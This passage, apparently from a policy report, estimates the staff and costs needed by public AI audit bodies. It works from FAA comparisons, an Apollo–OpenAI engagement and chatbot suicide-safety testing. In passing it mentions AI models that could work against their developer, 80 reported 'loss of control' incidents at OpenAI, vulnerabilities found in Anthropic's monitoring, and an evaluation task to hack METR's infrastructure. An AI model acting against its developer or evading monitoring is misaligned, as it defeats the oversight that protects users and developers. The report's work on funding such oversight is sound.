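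The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has about 6,500 people in the two programmes that certify and inspect aircraft and airlines, about 65 times AISI's technical staff. But many of them do other work, such as enforcement. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,800 do the equivalent of auditing, partly by assuming that staff divide their time equally between their programme's tasks.

The fairer ratio is therefore about 18 to 1, or somewhat higher because some of AISI's technical staff do research instead of testing. That ratio still doesn't show how many people AISI needs, because AI companies can release a model without AISI's approval, while aircraft need the FAA's approval to fly.

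Staff counts can also be misleadingly low. For company accounts, Stein and colleagues count only two public employees, both at the Securities and Exchange Commission, who handle the appointments and budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. They leave out the board's own inspectors. A government relying on this count might conclude that supervising private auditors costs almost nothing.

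To estimate how many staff AI audits would need, Stein and colleagues divided each regime's audit staff by its industry's revenue and multiplied the result by $25 billion, their figure for the American AI industry at the time.

| Regime | Public audit staff | Equivalent for the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Cybersecurity at nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
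| Cybersecurity of power grids | under 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | under 30 |
| Radio devices | under 30 | under 30 |
| Accounting | under 30 | under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude from this that a public body in a large jurisdiction may need hundreds of audit staff if AI remains as risky and concentrated as they expect. But the method produces strange results. The 40 nuclear specialists scale up to as many as 2,000, because they attribute only about half a billion dollars of revenue to the nuclear industry, while the 1,200 medical staff scale down to between 100 and 200. If AI companies doubled their prices and sold just as much, the method would double the estimated number of inspectors needed. Stein and colleagues call the estimates rough and acknowledge that an industry's size doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs.

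### An estimate from a real engagement

An actual assessment gives a better estimate of staffing. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, which is 24 person-months of work if all six are full-time. A public body that did two such assessments a year at each of six developers would need 288 person-months a year, or 24 full-time staff. Twice a year is a realistic frequency, since METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two rounds in 2026, in February and March and from August to October.

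The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the estimate | Person-months of assessment | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 288 | 24 |
| One assessment a year | 144 | 12 |
| Four assessments a year | 576 | 48 |
| Ten developers | 480 | 40 |
| Ten working months per person, after leave and training | 288 | 29 |
| Four subjects at each developer | 1,152 | 96 |
| Four subjects, ten working months, and one support post per evaluator | 1,152 | 230 |

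The number of risks a body covers affects its staffing needs most. Apollo's team will examine whether OpenAI's models could work against the company, not whether they help people build weapons or mistreat suicidal users. A body that also covered those risks would need separate teams for them. It would also need support staff to monitor released products, maintain the test software, protect sensitive material and handle legal disputes. If each evaluator required one support post, which is a guess, even a modest estimate would reach the hundreds of staff that Stein and colleagues predict.

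They also estimated the work task by task, for a future in which AI is high-risk. For each model, they would assign 10 to 100 people for a month to each of several jobs, such as having experts attack the model and studying how people use it. All the tasks in one evaluation add up to roughly 47 to 430 person-months. The true range is probably narrower, because the tasks are unlikely to all need the minimum or all need the maximum. At twelve evaluations a year, the body would need 47 to 430 full-time staff.

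By the same estimates, auditing a company's governance takes about one to nine person-months. A regulator could therefore complete at least five governance audits, and possibly many more, with the staff needed for one full model evaluation. If its funders judge it by the number of audits it completes, it has a strong reason to review documents instead of testing models.

None of these estimates covers emergencies. ITPro reports that California's lawsuit describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" at OpenAI. Three researchers spent six days on site investigating that attack. Eighty investigations of that size would take 1,440 person-days, or more than six years of one person's work, not counting the time to write reports. Most of the incidents were probably smaller, and OpenAI may dispute the count. But an oversight body that commits all its staff to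 scheduled assessments has nobody available to investigate incidents.

### What the chatbot test would cost

Testing a single claim takes far less work than assessing a whole company. Suppose evaluators run 3,000 conversations, each with 20 user messages and 20 replies. A user message averages 50 tokens, a reply 250, and the system prompt 2,000. The provider charges $5 per million tokens the model reads and $25 per million it writes. An evaluator should replace these assumed lengths and prices with the real ones.

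Before each reply, the model has to read the system prompt and the whole conversation so far, which is 2,050 tokens for the first reply and 7,750 for the twentieth. Over the conversation, it reads 98,000 tokens and writes 5,000, which costs about 62 cents. An automated judge reads the finished conversation once, with a scoring guide, for about 5 cents.

Clinicians cost more, and the table assumes they are paid $150 an hour and spend ten minutes on each conversation. Three clinicians first score 300 conversations to develop the guide, then review the about 63 conversations that a judge with 98% specificity would flag. An engineer and a statistician each work on the test for two months, at $182,000 a year.

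| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's replies | $1,850 |
| A model playing the user, at the same price | $1,850 |
| The automated judge | $160 |
| Clinicians developing the scoring guide | $22,500 |
| Clinicians reviewing flagged conversations | $4,700 |
| Engineer and statistician | $60,700 |
| Total | about $92,000 |

Computing makes up about 4% of the total. If tokens cost ten times as much, its share would rise to about 30%, and people would still be the main expense. The total leaves out lawyers, process auditors and the work of writing enough distinct scenarios. It also leaves out hidden reasoning, which would add $1,500 if the chatbot wrote 1,000 tokens of it before each reply.

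Because computing is cheap, the regulator shouldn't choose a small test to save money. A safe chatbot is much less likely to fail a test of 17,000 conversations by chance. The larger test would cost about $131,000, only 43% more than the small test, because the scoring guide and most of the engineering stay the same.

The provider's logs of real conversations already contain the chatbot's replies, so the regulator pays only for scoring. Without the judge, three clinicians would have to read all 3,000 conversations, which would take 1,500 hours and cost $225,000.

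Monitoring costs much more than a single test because it is continuous. At the volume in the earlier example, clinicians would have to review about 105 flagged conversations a day. Reading each one once would take about four full-time clinicians and cost roughly $960,000 a year. The regulator could require the provider to employ these reviewers and have its own clinicians rescore a random tenth of the flags. The regulator's clinicians would see about 14 unsafe conversations a month, enough to notice over time if the provider's reviewers were approving bad answers.

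### Why agents cost more to test

An agent can work on a task for hours, rereading its growing transcript at each step. Suppose it takes 200 steps, and each adds 2,000 tokens of commands and results. By the end, it will have read about 40 million tokens. At the same prices, this would cost about $200, compared with 62 cents for a chatbot conversation. A task with twice as many steps would cost four times as much, because the agent takes more steps and reads more at each one. Providers often discount text that a model has recently processed, so real bills can be much lower.

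The analysis can be expensive too. METR used about $400,000 of free model credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack, around 100 times the computing cost of the chatbot test. For its four-company report, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks, including one to hack METR's infrastructure.

A testing body without its own budget for computing may have to accept credits from the companies whose models it tests. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new British government AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in credits, roughly three years of AISI's basic funding. That may be a good deal for a laboratory that uses AI to detect diseases, but a body that checks the companies' safety claims should pay for its computing from public money or a levy.

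### Pay and hiring

According to Krywko, finding enough qualified people is one of the main problems facing AI auditors. Higher pay in industry is one likely reason. Stein and colleagues collected average salaries from two job websites in 2024. Financial accountants earned $85,000 to $95,000, cybersecurity analysts $120,000 to $123,000, and deep-learning engineers $150,000 to $182,000. A regulator that paid deep-learning engineers on an accountant's scale would therefore offer little more than half the market rate. Since these are averages across many employers, the gap with the leading AI companies is probably wider.

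AISI has shown that a government can recruit AI specialists even at lower pay. It says it was designed to work like a start-up inside government, and its chief technology officer previously led OpenAI's governance team. The chance to test unreleased models and advise ministers may make up for some of the difference in pay. METR recruited some of its researchers from leading doctoral programmes, which adds people to the field instead of moving them between evaluators.

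The evaluators are all expanding at once. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced an office in Washington, DC, and further hiring in the second half of the year for research, policy and national security. AISI has another £120 million to spend. If governments and donors increase budgets faster than people can learn the work, some of the money will raise salaries instead of adding staff.

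Vacancies also leave a body with fewer staff than its budget provides for. If each post takes six months to fill and people stay for three years, about one post in seven will be empty at any time, so a body would need 28 posts to keep 24 evaluators at work. It can shorten the gaps by looking for candidates before anyone leaves. In October 2026, four of the eight listings on the AI Security Institute's jobs page were invitations to express interest in a team or role.

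### What a small team can do

Small teams have found serious problems. One METR researcher took three weeks to find several vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, and three people produced a detailed account of the Hugging Face attack. Both investigations had unusual access and a fairly narrow question. Adding a few inexperienced people to work like this might slow the experts down.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thinks METR's team at Anthropic is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. In his experience, two security auditors will find real problems in the areas they have time to examine, but their report will give little information about the rest. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. His security company may benefit from demand for larger audits, but his argument is sound.

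A small team can prove that a fault exists, but it can't show that a company with thousands of systems and decisions has no others. The chatbot claim is harder to check than a single fault, but it covers only one product and one kind of conversation, so a small team can take a proper sample. Two evaluation engineers, a statistician, a lawyer, an investigator and a security specialist could probably do the work, with clinicians working part-time.

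### Stretching that team further

Regulators in different countries can share tests. AISI's Inspect is free to use, and METR has released Hawk, a platform for running very large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, which at least one government unit uses. Results are harder to share than software, because a good result in one country may not apply in another where the provider uses a different filter or minimum age. Test conversations also need adapting to each country, since a chatbot that gives a British user an American crisis line has made a mistake. Each additional body that holds the test questions also makes a leak more likely.

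Countries that rely on an ally for access to AI models can lose that access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. In September, AISI said that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

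This matters less for the chatbot, because a regulator can test a product already on sale in its own country. The regulator should still keep enough engineers to run the shared tests itself, in case the partner stops cooperating.

Contractors help when demand is uneven. Stein and colleagues recommend a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance so that a public body can call on them quickly. This arrangement would suit the chatbot's clinicians, because the regulator needs many of them for a few weeks and only a handful afterwards. Work on test software requires long-term staff. METR moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into permanent jobs, presumably to keep their knowledge of its systems.

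A regulator could also borrow staff. A health service could lend clinicians without creating a conflict of interest, unless it used the chatbot being assessed. An engineer on loan from an AI company could build tools and train colleagues, but shouldn't assess that company or see a competitor's secrets.

AI systems can take over much of the reading. The automated judge reduces each clinician's work on the 3,000 test conversations from 500 hours to about ten. That works because clinicians have written the scoring guide and can measure how often the judge is wrong. In the Hugging Face investigation, where nobody knew in advance what to look for, the researchers found their AI agents' analysis unreliable and had to check it. Regulators should expect AI to save less work in investigations than in routine scoring.

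Even with all this help, the regulator will have to leave some products untested. Ranking them by number of users can mislead, because a small product with a high failure rate can give as many unsafe answers as a large one. The invented provider has about 15,000 conversations a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it gives 15 unsafe answers a week. A companion app with only 200,000 users would have 300 such conversations a week if its users were similar. If it handled 5% of them badly, it would also give 15 unsafe answers, possibly without anyone having examined the app.

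The regulator could find the small app with a cheap screening test. If a chatbot fails in 5% of conversations, a test of 60 independent conversations has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. Screening 20 chatbots this way would take 1,200 conversations and about $1,500 of computing. The evaluators could then save the full test for products that failed the screen and for those with so many users that even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would harm many people.
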